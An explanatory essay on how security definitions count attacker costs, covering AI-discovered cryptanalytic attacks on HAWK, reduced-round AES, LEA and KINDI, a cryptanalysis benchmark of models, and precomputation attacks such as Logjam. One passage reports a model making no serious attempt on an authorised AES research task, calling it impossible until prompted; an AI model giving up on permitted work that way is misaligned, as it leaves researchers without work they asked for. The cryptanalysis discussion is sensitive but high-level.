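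Their example of a ranking that flips compares ML-KEM-768 with AES-192, the cipher that it should match. By their figures, the best classical attack on ML-KEM-768 takes 2^186 steps and 2^132 units of memory. Trying the keys of AES-192 takes 2^192 steps and a negligible amount of memory. If memory has a price of c, the two security levels are

ML-KEM-768: 186 + 132c bits
AES-192: 192 bits.

ML-KEM-768 is 6 bits weaker than its benchmark when memory is ignored, but 126 bits stronger when memory counts as much as time. The order reverses at c = 0.045. This matters in practice because, as Gupta and Rana note, NIST counts memory in its comparisons, while the French and German security agencies do not. For ML-KEM-512 and AES-128, the order reverses at c = 0.12, although the paper's abstract gives the 4–5% figure for that pair.

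The paper describes the crossing point as pricing memory at 4.5% of the unit of time. The price multiplies the logarithm of the memory, so a price of c means multiplying the number of steps by the amount of memory raised to the power c. At c = 0.045, that is a factor of about 64. The reversal is real, and the conventions on either side of it both have serious defenders, but they are further apart than the percentage suggests.

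Gupta and Rana also prove that once two profiles cross, no single rating can respect the underlying costs, rank every pair of schemes and stay independent of the choice of cost model. Anyone who states security as a single number of bits has therefore assumed a particular machine for the attacker, usually without naming it. This conclusion applies fairly directly to AI-enabled attacks, because an attacker who rents a model by the token and one who owns a data centre face different prices for the same method of attack.

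The framework takes the list of known attacks as given, however, and leaves out the work of finding a new one. Adding an attack to the list can lower a scheme's profile but never raise it. In the framework's chronology of broken schemes, every failure came from a previously unknown attack, and none from a change in prices. Adding Anthropic's quantum algorithm for lattices to the list would change nothing for now. Under the framework's quantum cost model, the best known attack on ML-KEM-512 takes about 2^107 operations, and the new algorithm would have to improve by more than 890 bits before it lowered the scheme's profile.

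## What happens to a proof when an AI model finds a better attack?

AI models have begun to find attacks that human cryptographers missed. What such an attack does to a security guarantee depends on which part of the guarantee it affects. The bound for the encryption scheme built from a pseudorandom function F contains all the parts:

Adv(A against the scheme) ≤ Adv(D against F) + q/2^λ.

The reduction proves this inequality. The hardness assumption is that Adv(D against F) is negligible for every efficient D. To set the security level, cryptographers put a number on that term at a particular key size, based on the best attack they know of.

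A correct reduction holds against any AI model, because it already covers every efficient adversary. A model can at most show that a published proof was never correct, and such errors may turn out to be common. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) describes asking language models to check the security proofs in papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, one of the field's main conferences. The models found problems in most of the proofs. Aumasson, who helped design the BLAKE family of hash functions, adds that a result may still be true even if its proof is faulty.

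The hardness assumption and the security level both depend on what people have found so far. The assumption fails if someone finds an efficient algorithm that it rules out, while the security level falls with any attack that needs fewer computing resources than the best known one. Either can happen without the other. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis made no real puzzle easier to solve. The attack on the signature scheme HAWK lowered the scheme's security level, but it still takes exponential time.

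### Finding an attack is free in the definition

The definition of security limits an adversary's running time and queries, but not the time or money people spend looking for the attack. An attack nobody has thought of therefore counts against a scheme as much as one anybody can download.

For example, the flaw that Anthropic's model Claude exploited in HAWK had been in the design all along. By the definition, HAWK was as insecure when its designers submitted it to NIST as when Anthropic published the attack, although its security level fell in between.

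It is prudent for a designer to treat finding as free, since nobody can predict how clever future attackers will be. But many real systems have been safe mainly because attacks on them were expensive to find, and this is the cost that AI models change most. Once somebody has turned a method into a program, the program takes the same number of steps whether a person or a model devised it. (A neural network that runs as part of the attack is a separate case.)

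An attacker pays once to find an attack, then pays again to run it against each target. If finding the attack costs $100,000, an attacker with 10,000 victims spends only $10 per victim on finding it. Cryptographic schemes are especially exposed to this because a flaw in a popular scheme affects every system that uses it.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for the cost of finding an attack. In the two main experiments, researchers had the model Claude Mythos Preview look for attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of AES.

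HAWK was a candidate in NIST's competition for additional signature schemes that resist quantum computers. It had reached the third round after two years of expert review. Its security depends on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which is roughly to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another.

Several copies of the model worked together in an isolated environment, with mathematical software and access to published papers. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The copies reviewed the literature, worked through the mathematics and ran experiments. One copy dismissed the central idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

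Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage fees. The attack relies on a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether an attacker could efficiently find one in HAWK's lattice.

For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. This brings the attack within reach of ordinary computers, though Aumasson calls HAWK-256 a toy version. For HAWK-512, he reports that the estimated security level fell from its 128-bit target to at most 108 bits and, more speculatively, to as little as 81. Even 2^81 steps would be about 260,000 times as many as the SHA-1 collision took, so the attack on HAWK-512 remains impractical.

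The attack roughly halves the lattice's dimension but reduces the security in bits by less. HAWK-256 keeps 38 of its 64 bits, and HAWK-512 may keep as many as 108 of its 128. Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which is somewhat stronger than these figures support.

According to Anthropic, HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore the security it lost, which would remove much of its appeal as a signature scheme. HAWK has since dropped out of the competition.

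The $100,000 paid for a search that succeeded. Anthropic later examined other schemes, but it reports costs only for HAWK and AES, and none for searches that found nothing. An attacker who picks a target in advance therefore can't assume that spending $100,000 will produce a break. The experiment also doesn't measure how much cheaper the model made the discovery, because nobody has reported how many hours reviewers spent looking for similar flaws during the two years they missed this one.

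### A week to find, a month to check

AES encrypts a block of data by repeating a scrambling operation called a round, and AES-128 uses ten rounds. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how quickly the computation needed for an attack grows as rounds are added. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from earlier papers that put the best attacks at roughly 2^16 steps against five rounds, 2^40 against six and 2^100 against seven.

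In its first runs on AES, the model made no serious attempt and wrote that nothing easy was left to find in the most studied block cipher in existence. A researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a good amount of prompting, and the model rewrote its working instructions to look for new ideas. After the researcher suggested attacking seven rounds of the cipher, the model received three more substantive prompts, none of which contained mathematics. They told it to stop looking for simple attacks, keep to the same target and aim for something worth publishing.

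Three days later the model had produced the central idea, and a few days after that, a complete attack. By then it had generated about a billion output tokens, again at a cost of roughly $100,000. Earlier attacks of this type build a large table in advance and look up values in it, and at one stage they must try 256 possibilities for an unknown quantity. The new method avoids this guessing. Each lookup takes more work, but with some further savings the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of the same type, depending on how running time is measured.

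A factor of 800 is slightly less than 2^10, whereas the gap between attacking six rounds and attacking seven is about 2^60. The attacker still needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen plaintexts under one key. A machine that encrypted a trillion blocks a second would take more than a trillion years to supply them. The result does not apply to the full ten rounds. Aumasson considers the failure to find a stronger attack on AES perhaps more significant than the attack itself, because the model searched hard for one.

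Nobody can run an attack of this size, so researchers can only verify it by checking the argument. Anthropic reports that two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Neither was an expert in cryptography, and researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough of it to check the result and write the paper. The Hacker News concluded that the human cost was higher than the cost of running the model. Whether that is true in money depends on the researchers' pay, since 500 hours of work would have to cost $200 an hour to match the model's bill. The human work clearly took more calendar time, since the model took about a week.

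An attack that is practical to run is easy to check by choosing a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. Anthropic could do this for HAWK-256 and for a later attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. LEA has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. Claude's attack on 13 rounds needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, although Anthropic had not yet worked out the exact number of plaintexts or why some keys are harder to recover. Claude also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where earlier work had required more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts. Neither the LEA attack nor the Serpent attack threatens the full version of the cipher.

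Anthropic expects checking results to become the bottleneck in cryptographic research, as it already is for software bugs that models find. If so, the delay will mostly affect defenders. Attackers want attacks they can run, and they can test those by running them. The people who set security levels also have to assess attacks that nobody can run, because those attacks show how much margin a scheme has left. If models produce claims of such attacks faster than experts can check them, published security levels will become less reliable, even if every claim is made public.

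Machine-checked arguments could help. The researchers behind the AES attack recommended expressing the field's attack techniques in a formal language. Aumasson agrees, complaining that too many papers on symmetric ciphers invent their own notation for fundamentally the same method. Proof-checking software can't do much with such papers until somebody translates them into a formal language.

### Security games with a working adversary

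Two expensive successes don't show how often models succeed. Fluri and colleagues, from Anthropic, ETH Zurich and other universities, tested models on a much larger set of targets by turning security games into software. Their benchmark has 191 tasks, each built on one real cryptographic algorithm. Most were entries in four NIST competitions, so nobody planted their weaknesses for the test.

The model receives the algorithm's source code and chooses one of the available games, such as the chosen-plaintext game. It then writes a program to play the adversary. The challenger runs separately, holds all the keys and answers only the queries that the game allows. The benchmark confirms a break by running the program again against fresh secrets.

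In games that end with a guess at a coin toss, the program has to win at least 17 games out of 20. Blind guessing succeeds about 0.1% of the time. The designer has to meet a much stricter standard under the textbook definition. An adversary that wins 60% of its games has an advantage of 0.1, and if that advantage persists as the security parameter grows, it counts as a complete break. The same adversary would pass this test less than 2% of the time, so the benchmark misses weak attacks as well as slow ones.

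The first tier contains 49 algorithms with known practical attacks. Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack on the 142 algorithms in the second tier, except for four whose known attacks were too slow for the first. Many of the algorithms in the second tier are probably secure, so the models also attacked three weakened versions of each. Every model had two hours per task and two attempts.

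| Model | First tier, schemes broken (of 49) | Second tier, schemes broken in any version (of 142) | Second tier, success rate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |

Older models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the first tier, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine.

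Fluri and colleagues then gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. It broke 47 of the 49 first-tier schemes and 75 in the second tier. In about 49 of the 57 newly solved tasks, the model had already found the weakness during the two-hour run. It spent the extra time finding a workable method, writing and debugging the code, and letting long computations finish. One of the new successes was SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition before researchers broke it. Mythos 5 needed 8.9 hours to carry out the published attack.

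That example also shows a weakness of the first tier as evidence. Nearly every attack in that tier was already in the literature, so a model that appears to find an attack may be remembering it. To test this, Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The best attack on its core component was published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Two models recovered the secret when they could request 25 outputs from that component, but none succeeded with 15, whereas the published attack needs only 11. No model rediscovered the published attack's main method. The two that succeeded used a simpler approach, including one trick that the attack paper did not contain. This suggests real analytical ability, but less than that of the best human specialists on that problem.

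Together, the five models broke 14 second-tier schemes at full strength. Ten had bugs in the submitted code, two had specifications that allowed insecure versions, and only two had flaws in the design itself. One of the two design flaws was in SpoC, an authenticated cipher from NIST's competition for small-device cryptography. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same attack, which recovers SpoC's full 128-bit key after two queries by exploiting how the scheme handles a special case. Earlier public attacks worked only on weakened versions or needed large amounts of data.

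The other was KINDI, where the flaw was in the proof. KINDI lets two parties set up a shared key, and its designers wanted it to withstand an adversary that may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge. The receiver usually guards against this by encrypting the decrypted value again and checking that the result matches the ciphertext that arrived. KINDI's designers left out this check, which takes extra time. They justified leaving it out with a lemma, a step in their security proof, stating that only one ciphertext can decrypt to any given shared key.

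The lemma is false. A small change to a ciphertext can leave the shared key unchanged, and Mythos 5 used this to build an attack that recovers the receiver's secret key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of the mistake. The attack gives no evidence about how hard the lattice problem behind KINDI is. The designers' reduction did not connect that problem to the security of the scheme, so the theorem was false. A computer proof checker would have rejected this step.

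### Will symmetric ciphers hold up better?

Aumasson is confident that language models will not break AES or any other established symmetric scheme, in which both parties share one secret key. He quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who calls these ciphers messy and robust. Green compares designing one to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement, because each operation is quick to apply but the result is very hard to untangle. He thinks many more hours of raw intelligence probably won't change that.

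Aumasson adds that the best-known ways of using a cipher to encrypt long messages have sound security proofs, which leaves the core of the cipher as the main target. He also says that designers of that core try to remove every pattern that would let an attacker describe the computation more simply. BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs. Addition destroys the regularities that XOR would preserve, and vice versa.

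The main remaining method of attack is differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker chooses pairs of inputs with a particular difference and looks for a pattern in the outputs. Aumasson argues that people have explored this method thoroughly, so a model is unlikely to find an entirely new class of attack there. Cryptanalysts also often discover a bias by running experiments, without fully understanding its cause, and he thinks that having to design and interpret those experiments makes the task harder for a model.

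Public-key schemes can't avoid structure in the same way. They need functions that only the holder of a secret can reverse, and cryptographers know few mathematical objects that provide them. Attackers can also exploit the structure that makes a reduction possible, as with the symmetry in HAWK's lattice and Anthropic's November attack on structured lattice problems. In that sense, a security proof is not a sign that a scheme will fare better against AI models. AES has no reduction to a simpler problem, so its security has to be assumed directly.

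The evidence from July mostly fits this argument. The model reduced the work needed to attack HAWK-512 by a factor of at least 2^20, and the work needed for its chosen type of attack on seven-round AES by a factor of less than 2^10. LEA fits less well. It is the kind of patternless cipher that Aumasson describes, yet the data needed to attack it fell from 2^98 pairs of plaintexts to under 2^30 plaintexts, a far larger improvement than either of the others. The main protection LEA's designers gave it was the 11 further rounds that the attack does not reach. LEA has also received less scrutiny than AES, so there was more left for a model to find. Aumasson's argument from long testing is therefore stronger for AES than for the many ciphers that few people have tried to break.

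At the end of July, Aumasson also predicted more broadly that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme, including public-key schemes. Events in December have put that prediction in doubt.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances in AI pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

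A separate, more urgent NSA notice on the same day told operators of national security systems, which include those that store classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems* (Shao, 2026) quotes the agency as calling the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The NSA said adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An attack developed in five years can therefore still expose a message sent today, so data that must stay secret for years can be at risk even without an immediate threat.

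*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the NSA did not identify the affected systems or describe the discoveries. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster transition on the same day. The security expert Bruce Schneier was less comfortable with it. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he wrote that the advice surprised him and noted that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. If years of failed attacks are the main reason to trust a scheme, there is less reason to trust a newer one.

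NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It too asked organisations to speed up their transition, and said cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections given how capable AI has become as an analytic tool.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December. Each had independently found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on while recently testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and, according to the companies, "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November lattice papers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods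 and the exact timelines.

The companies did not disclose whether the findings refute a hardness assumption or only lower a security level, or what resources any attack would require. Their plans are some evidence of how seriously they take the problem. Both had expected to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

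A weakness can pose no immediate threat either because the attack takes too much computation to run or because very few people know of a practical attack. The public is safe in the first case until someone improves the attack, and in the second until someone else finds it. The official assurances do not distinguish between the two cases. Safety in the second depends entirely on how hard the attack is to find, and AI models are making attacks easier to find.

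Secrecy keeps that cost high for outsiders, as do the extra safeguards that both companies are adding to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Safeguards had already kept GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 out of Fluri and colleagues' tests, but those tests did include GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, and it broke 32 of the 49 first-tier schemes. The announcements may also help a determined searcher a little, because people now know that there is something to find. Claude's first attempts on AES failed because it treated the task as impossible, and encouragement without any technical help changed its approach.

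### When the public figure is out of date

A published security level is at best an upper limit on the computation the best-informed attacker needs. Anyone who knows a better attack needs less, and nobody else can tell. Anthropic shared its attack on HAWK with the scheme's designers in June 2026 and published it on 28 July, so the published level for HAWK-512 was at least 20 bits too high for at least four weeks. The delay for the weaknesses announced in December is unknown, because the companies are withholding the dates and the published levels have not changed.

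Longer lags have happened without AI. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while they were working on the Data Encryption Standard, the predecessor of AES. They kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academic researchers published the technique around 1990, so for about sixteen years designers working in public did not know about what became the main method of attacking ciphers. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

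In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) objects that the government will not say which encryption is weak and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. He argues that people are panicking without solid information, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. He wants cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to talk about them. But publishing the details would make the attacks almost effortless to find before most systems had moved to something safer.

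Shafi Goldwasser, whose 1984 paper with Micali introduced the polynomially bounded adversary into the definition of encryption, took a middle position on 4 December in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten deployed systems, but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. She thinks AI can help establish what breaking a cryptosystem fundamentally requires, and that confidence in a scheme should come from its ability to withstand rigorous attack. She does not think the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. Goldwasser also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

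She also advises designers to choose key sizes large enough to withstand the improvements in attacks that AI will bring. That margin has to cover attacks nobody has found yet, and the results so far give little guidance on how large it should be. In a single study, a model took less than 10 bits off one type of attack on seven-round AES, between 20 and 47 bits off HAWK-512, and about 68 bits off the data needed to attack 13 rounds of LEA. A larger key also would not have fixed KINDI's false lemma.

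## How should the cost of training a model be counted?

Training a model before an attack can take far more computation than the attack itself. The definition of security doesn't count this computation, just as it doesn't count the work of finding an attack. Cryptographers were debating this omission well before neural networks could attack ciphers, because the same problem arises when an attacker builds a huge lookup table in advance.

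### Free advice

Definitions of security come in two versions. A uniform adversary is one program of fixed length that has to handle every key size. A non-uniform adversary also receives an advice string, which is extra data that can differ for each key size. It computes

M(x, a_n),

where M is an ordinary polynomial-time program, x is an input of length n, and a_n is the advice for that length. The advice can be at most polynomially long, but there is no limit on the work needed to find it.

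An MIT course handout, *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, shows how powerful this makes the adversary. No ordinary program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. But if we number these questions and write the nth one as a string of n ones, there is only one question of each length, and one bit of advice answers it. Nobody could compute all of these bits, but the definition only requires them to exist.

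Most theoretical definitions allow non-uniform adversaries. According to the handout, they do so because a scheme that withstands a stronger adversary is safer, and because real attackers prepare attacks on widely used systems in advance.

The weights of a trained model, which are the numbers that training adjusts, resemble an advice string because both are long pieces of data, prepared beforehand, that make a general program good at a particular task. The analogy is imperfect because the advice can be the best string that exists, while training finds a good one with the resources available. A non-uniform adversary also gets new advice for each of infinitely many key sizes, whereas a model has a single finite set of weights. A programmer can copy those weights into an ordinary program, so even a uniform adversary can use any existing model without training it. We therefore need a different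 measure of the adversary's resources to count the training.

### A program that nobody can write

Treating every existing program as available to the attacker has an odd consequence for hash functions. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. A hash function accepts more inputs than it has outputs, so collisions must exist, and therefore so must a short program that prints one. Because that program runs almost instantly and always succeeds, no fixed hash function is collision-resistant under the usual definition.

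Rogaway (2007) pointed out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that people who call a hash function collision-resistant mean that nobody knows an efficient way to find a collision. This seems impossible to express mathematically. The traditional solution was to define security for a large family of hash functions and draw one at random after fixing the adversary, because the adversary can't contain a collision for every function in the family. Rogaway objected that NIST published SHA-1 as a single function and never claimed to have drawn it from a family.

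Rogaway's own solution was to state theorems that give an explicit procedure for turning an attack on a protocol into a collision in the hash function it uses. Anyone who knows such an attack then also knows a collision. A typical theorem would state only that if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then an efficient program for finding collisions exists. This is worthless for a fixed hash function, because such a program exists even if the protocol is insecure.

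In the strongest form of these theorems, the attacker does not need to understand the attack. Rogaway's examples of an opaque attacker are a tamper-resistant device and a human brain, and a language model rented over the internet would also qualify. The reduction for the encryption scheme built from F has this form, since D runs A without using any details of how A works.

Such a theorem also gives a guarantee that depends on what people currently know. If a signature scheme has an explicit reduction to factoring, and nobody learns how to factor huge numbers for another 100 years, then nobody can forge its signatures during that time.

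A program can exist mathematically before anyone knows how to write it, but that difference can disappear quickly. A program that prints a SHA-1 collision existed in 1995, when NIST published the function, but nobody could write it until Stevens and colleagues found a collision in 2017. Anyone can now print that collision with almost no computation.

### An attack that takes longer to prepare than to run

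Concrete security has the same weakness. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, showed that it gives misleading security levels for several widely used systems. One is P-256, an elliptic curve that many internet protocols use. It is a set of about 2^256 points with a rule for adding them. A secret key is a number k, and the public key is the sum of k copies of a fixed point P. The standard way to recover k from the public key takes about 2^128 additions.

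The attack starts with a precomputation. The attacker walks from point to point using a rule in which each point determines the next, so two walks that land on the same point follow the same path from then on. The attacker makes about 2^85 walks of about 2^85 steps each, all starting from known multiples of P, and stores the endpoints. The walks cover about 2^170 of the 2^256 points.

The attacker then starts a new walk from a victim's public key. Each step has a chance of about 2^−86 of landing on a point that an earlier walk covered. After about 2^86 steps, the new walk has probably landed on such a point, which leads it to a stored endpoint from which the attacker can calculate k.

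By the standard definition, precomputation lowers the security level of P-256 from 128 bits to about 86. But the precomputation takes about 2^170 steps, trillions of times as many as the ordinary attack. Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about. They found a similar problem with AES-128, where tables that take about 2^128 steps to build would allow an attack that takes about 2^86 steps.

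Concrete definitions had added the length of the adversary's program to its running time to prevent this. That rules out a program containing a table of all 2^128 AES keys, but a table with 2^86 entries adds only 2^86. The rule undercounts the training of a model even more. A trillion 16-bit weights add about 2^44 to the running time, even if training them took 10^26 operations, or about 2^86.

Bernstein and Lange argue that overestimating the attacker can lead people to choose worse systems. For example, the signature scheme DSA uses two primes, and a user with a fixed amount of computing power has to decide how large to make each one. The usual choice is 3,072 bits for one and 256 for the other. A user who didn't count the attacker's precomputation would instead pick about 2,705 and 330 bits. That choice loses several bits of security against attackers who have to do the precomputation.

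They considered four repairs:

- **Counting logic gates instead of program steps.** This barely helps, because the attacks can look up entries in large batches, which takes relatively few gates.
- **Multiplying the area of a chip by the time it runs.** A chip that stores a huge table could use the same area to run many searches in parallel. By this measure, precomputation gives almost no advantage in the attacks that matter.
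- **Requiring that someone could find the attack.** A small program B, with a limited running time, must print the attack program A, whose cost is also limited. The insecurity of a system is then the highest success probability of any A that such a B can print.
- **Requiring one attack to work on a whole family of systems.** This stops the precomputation, but the definition no longer applies to AES or P-256 specifically.

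Bernstein and Lange recommend combining chip area with the requirement that someone could find the attack, meaning that a small program B could produce the attack A. A training run fits this requirement quite naturally, with B as the training program and A as an attack that includes the finished model. But a large language model learns from trillions of words, which B would have to contain or collect, so the limit on B's size would have to be generous.

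They also imagined people building machines that find algorithms the people would not have found themselves. They suggested describing this as a chain of programs, each printing the next, with a limit on the resources each one uses. For an AI-enabled attack, the chain could have three links: training the model, using it to search for an attack, and running what it finds.

### Does a stronger adversary make a stronger theorem?

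Many cryptographers still defend the non-uniform model. They accept that it includes unrealistic attackers, but think a theorem is stronger if it covers them too. In *Another look at non-uniformity*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) called the model "unnatural and undesirable" for practical security proofs.

Koblitz and Menezes (2019) explain in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that their main objection is to the assumption behind the theorem. A theorem that covers attackers with free advice (a non-uniform theorem) must also assume that the underlying problem is hard for solvers with free advice. Cryptanalysts mostly look for attacks that people could find, so their decades of failure are little evidence for this stronger assumption. The non-uniform theorem has both a stronger conclusion and a stronger assumption than the uniform one, so neither implies the other.

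Their main example is a 2006 proof by Mihir Bellare for NMAC, a method of detecting tampered messages. The reduction used a pair of messages that maximises a certain probability. The pair exists, but nobody has a practical way to find it. Bellare then calculated the guarantee from the best ordinary attack on the underlying hash function, which was to guess the key. He concluded that, for messages of up to 2^20 blocks, NMAC was secure for about 2^44 queries with the hash function MD5 and 2^60 with SHA-1.

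Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that a reduction with free advice must be compared with the best attack that also gets free advice. Such an attack can use an input chosen to make one output bit as biased as possible. With this correction, the guarantee falls to at most 2^22 queries for MD5 and 2^30 for SHA-1. Bellare replied that concrete security is inherently non-uniform and that he had expected his readers to know this.

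Explicit reductions avoid most of this dispute. A reduction that needs no advice turns an attack without advice into a solution without advice, and an attack with advice into a solution with advice. According to the MIT handout, most natural reductions are of this kind. The encryption theorem therefore remains useful however we count training, as long as we count it the same way for attacks on F.

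### Sharing a one-off cost

Precomputation becomes a serious threat when an attacker can reuse it. If the precomputation costs P, each use of the attack costs R, and there are N targets, then

average cost per target = P/N + R.

As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the average approaches R.

The best-known example is Logjam, an attack that researchers carried out in 2015 against Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two computers use a large public prime number to agree on a secret key. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack. Many web servers still supported 512-bit primes, left over from US export rules of the 1990s, and an attacker who could intercept a connection could trick a browser into accepting one.

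The best method of recovering the key has a first stage that depends only on the prime. Its three parts took 7,600, 21,400 and 60,000 core-hours (a core-hour is an hour of work by one processor core), so P is 89,000 core-hours. Recovering the key from each exchange then took about 70 seconds on 36 cores, so R is 0.7 core-hours.

| Key exchanges attacked, N | Precomputation per target (core-hours) | Average cost per target (core-hours) |
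|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89,000 | 89,001 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 89.7 |
| 37,000 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

The third row is for attacking one connection to each popular website that used the most common prime. Adrian and colleagues scanned 539,000 popular sites with encrypted connections and found that 8.4% accepted 512-bit primes. Of these, 82%, or about 37,000 sites, used the same prime.

Sharing a prime also changed which of two systems took less computation to break. By their measurements, breaking one 512-bit RSA key took about four days on the same 36-core machine, or about 3,500 core-hours. Each RSA key has its own number to factor, so an attacker has to repeat nearly all of that work for every key. Breaking Diffie–Hellman took about 26 times as much computation as breaking RSA for a single target, but less in total when more than about 26 targets shared the prime.

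Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could plausibly do the same for 1,024-bit primes. One precomputation would have allowed passive eavesdropping on 18% of popular encrypted websites, and a second would have exposed 66% of one common type of virtual private network. They found leaked NSA documents consistent with the agency having done this. Browser makers responded to the attack by rejecting short primes.

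Some precomputations are not worthwhile even when shared across many targets. Against P-256, spreading 2^170 steps of precomputation over 2^40 targets, about a trillion, still leaves 2^130 steps per target, which is more than the ordinary attack needs. An attacker with that many targets would need fewer steps by solving them together and reusing partial results. Earlier work found that this divides the steps per target by the square root of the number of targets, giving about 2^108. The precomputation that makes the final attack fastest therefore does not always minimize the average number of steps per target.

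For a general-purpose AI model, P also depends on who pays for the training. The developer pays once and recovers the money from millions of customers, few of whom are attackers. An attacker who rents the model pays a small share of the training cost through usage fees, as in the roughly $100,000 search that broke HAWK, and one who downloads free weights pays none of it. Only an organisation that trains a model specifically to attack systems must recover the full cost from its attacks. Estimates of what attackers will pay after a model's release should therefore exclude the developer's training bill, but estimates of who could build such a model should include it.

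### Any one of a million keys

Attackers can benefit from having many possible targets, even without precomputation. The chosen-plaintext game has one key, but a criminal may be satisfied with breaking into anyone's account. In a multi-user security game, the challenger draws n keys, and the adversary can query any user's oracle. For a message authentication scheme, the adversary wins by forging a message from any one of the users.

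The usual reduction to a single user picks one of the n users at random and hopes that the adversary will attack that one. It draws the other n − 1 keys itself, so it can answer all queries about them. Its guess is right with probability 1/n, which gives

Adv(against n users) ≤ n × Adv(against one user).

The bound therefore weakens in proportion to the number of users. Suppose an attacker has a 2^−48 chance of breaking one user's key, as in the earlier example of trying 2^80 keys of AES-128. With about a billion (2^30) users, the bound rises to 2^−18, or about 1 in 260,000.

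An actual attack can gain the full factor of n from having n users to target, as with the message authentication schemes mentioned earlier. If every user encrypts the same known block with AES-128, an attacker can encrypt that block under a trial key and compare the result with all n ciphertexts at once. With 2^30 users, finding someone's key takes about 2^98 trials instead of 2^128. Bernstein and Lange calculate that finding all the users' keys takes about the same resources, measured by chip area and time, as finding one. Koblitz and Menezes also describe attacks on three published encryption schemes that are n times faster against n users, although all three schemes have single-user security proofs.

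Better designs can avoid the loss, and for several types of scheme cryptographers have since proved bounds that hardly depend on the number of users. But these proofs need checking too. In 2002, researchers published a proof that Schnorr signatures lose almost no security when there are many users, and in 2015 Bernstein found a mistake in it. He also showed that hashing each user's public key along with the message would restore the result, and the Internet Engineering Task Force required this in its standard.

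Multi-user bounds assume that the attacker doesn't care whose key it gets. A spy who wants one diplomat's messages gains nothing from a billion other users, unless they all share something that makes precomputation worthwhile. The proofs can also be misleading. If everyone uses the same elliptic curve, there is a simple proof that breaking at least one user's key is about as hard as breaking a chosen user's key, but no comparably good proof is known for the case where everyone uses a different curve. Koblitz and Menezes think it defies common sense to conclude that a shared curve is safer, and Logjam showed the danger of sharing parameters across thousands of servers.

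ML-KEM avoids the risk by generating new public equations for each key pair, so a precomputation based on one set does not carry over to the next.

### When the model carries out the attack

In most of the AI-assisted attacks described so far, a language model found a method and wrote an ordinary program to carry it out. In learned cryptanalysis, a neural network performs part of the attack, and training it can take most of the computation.

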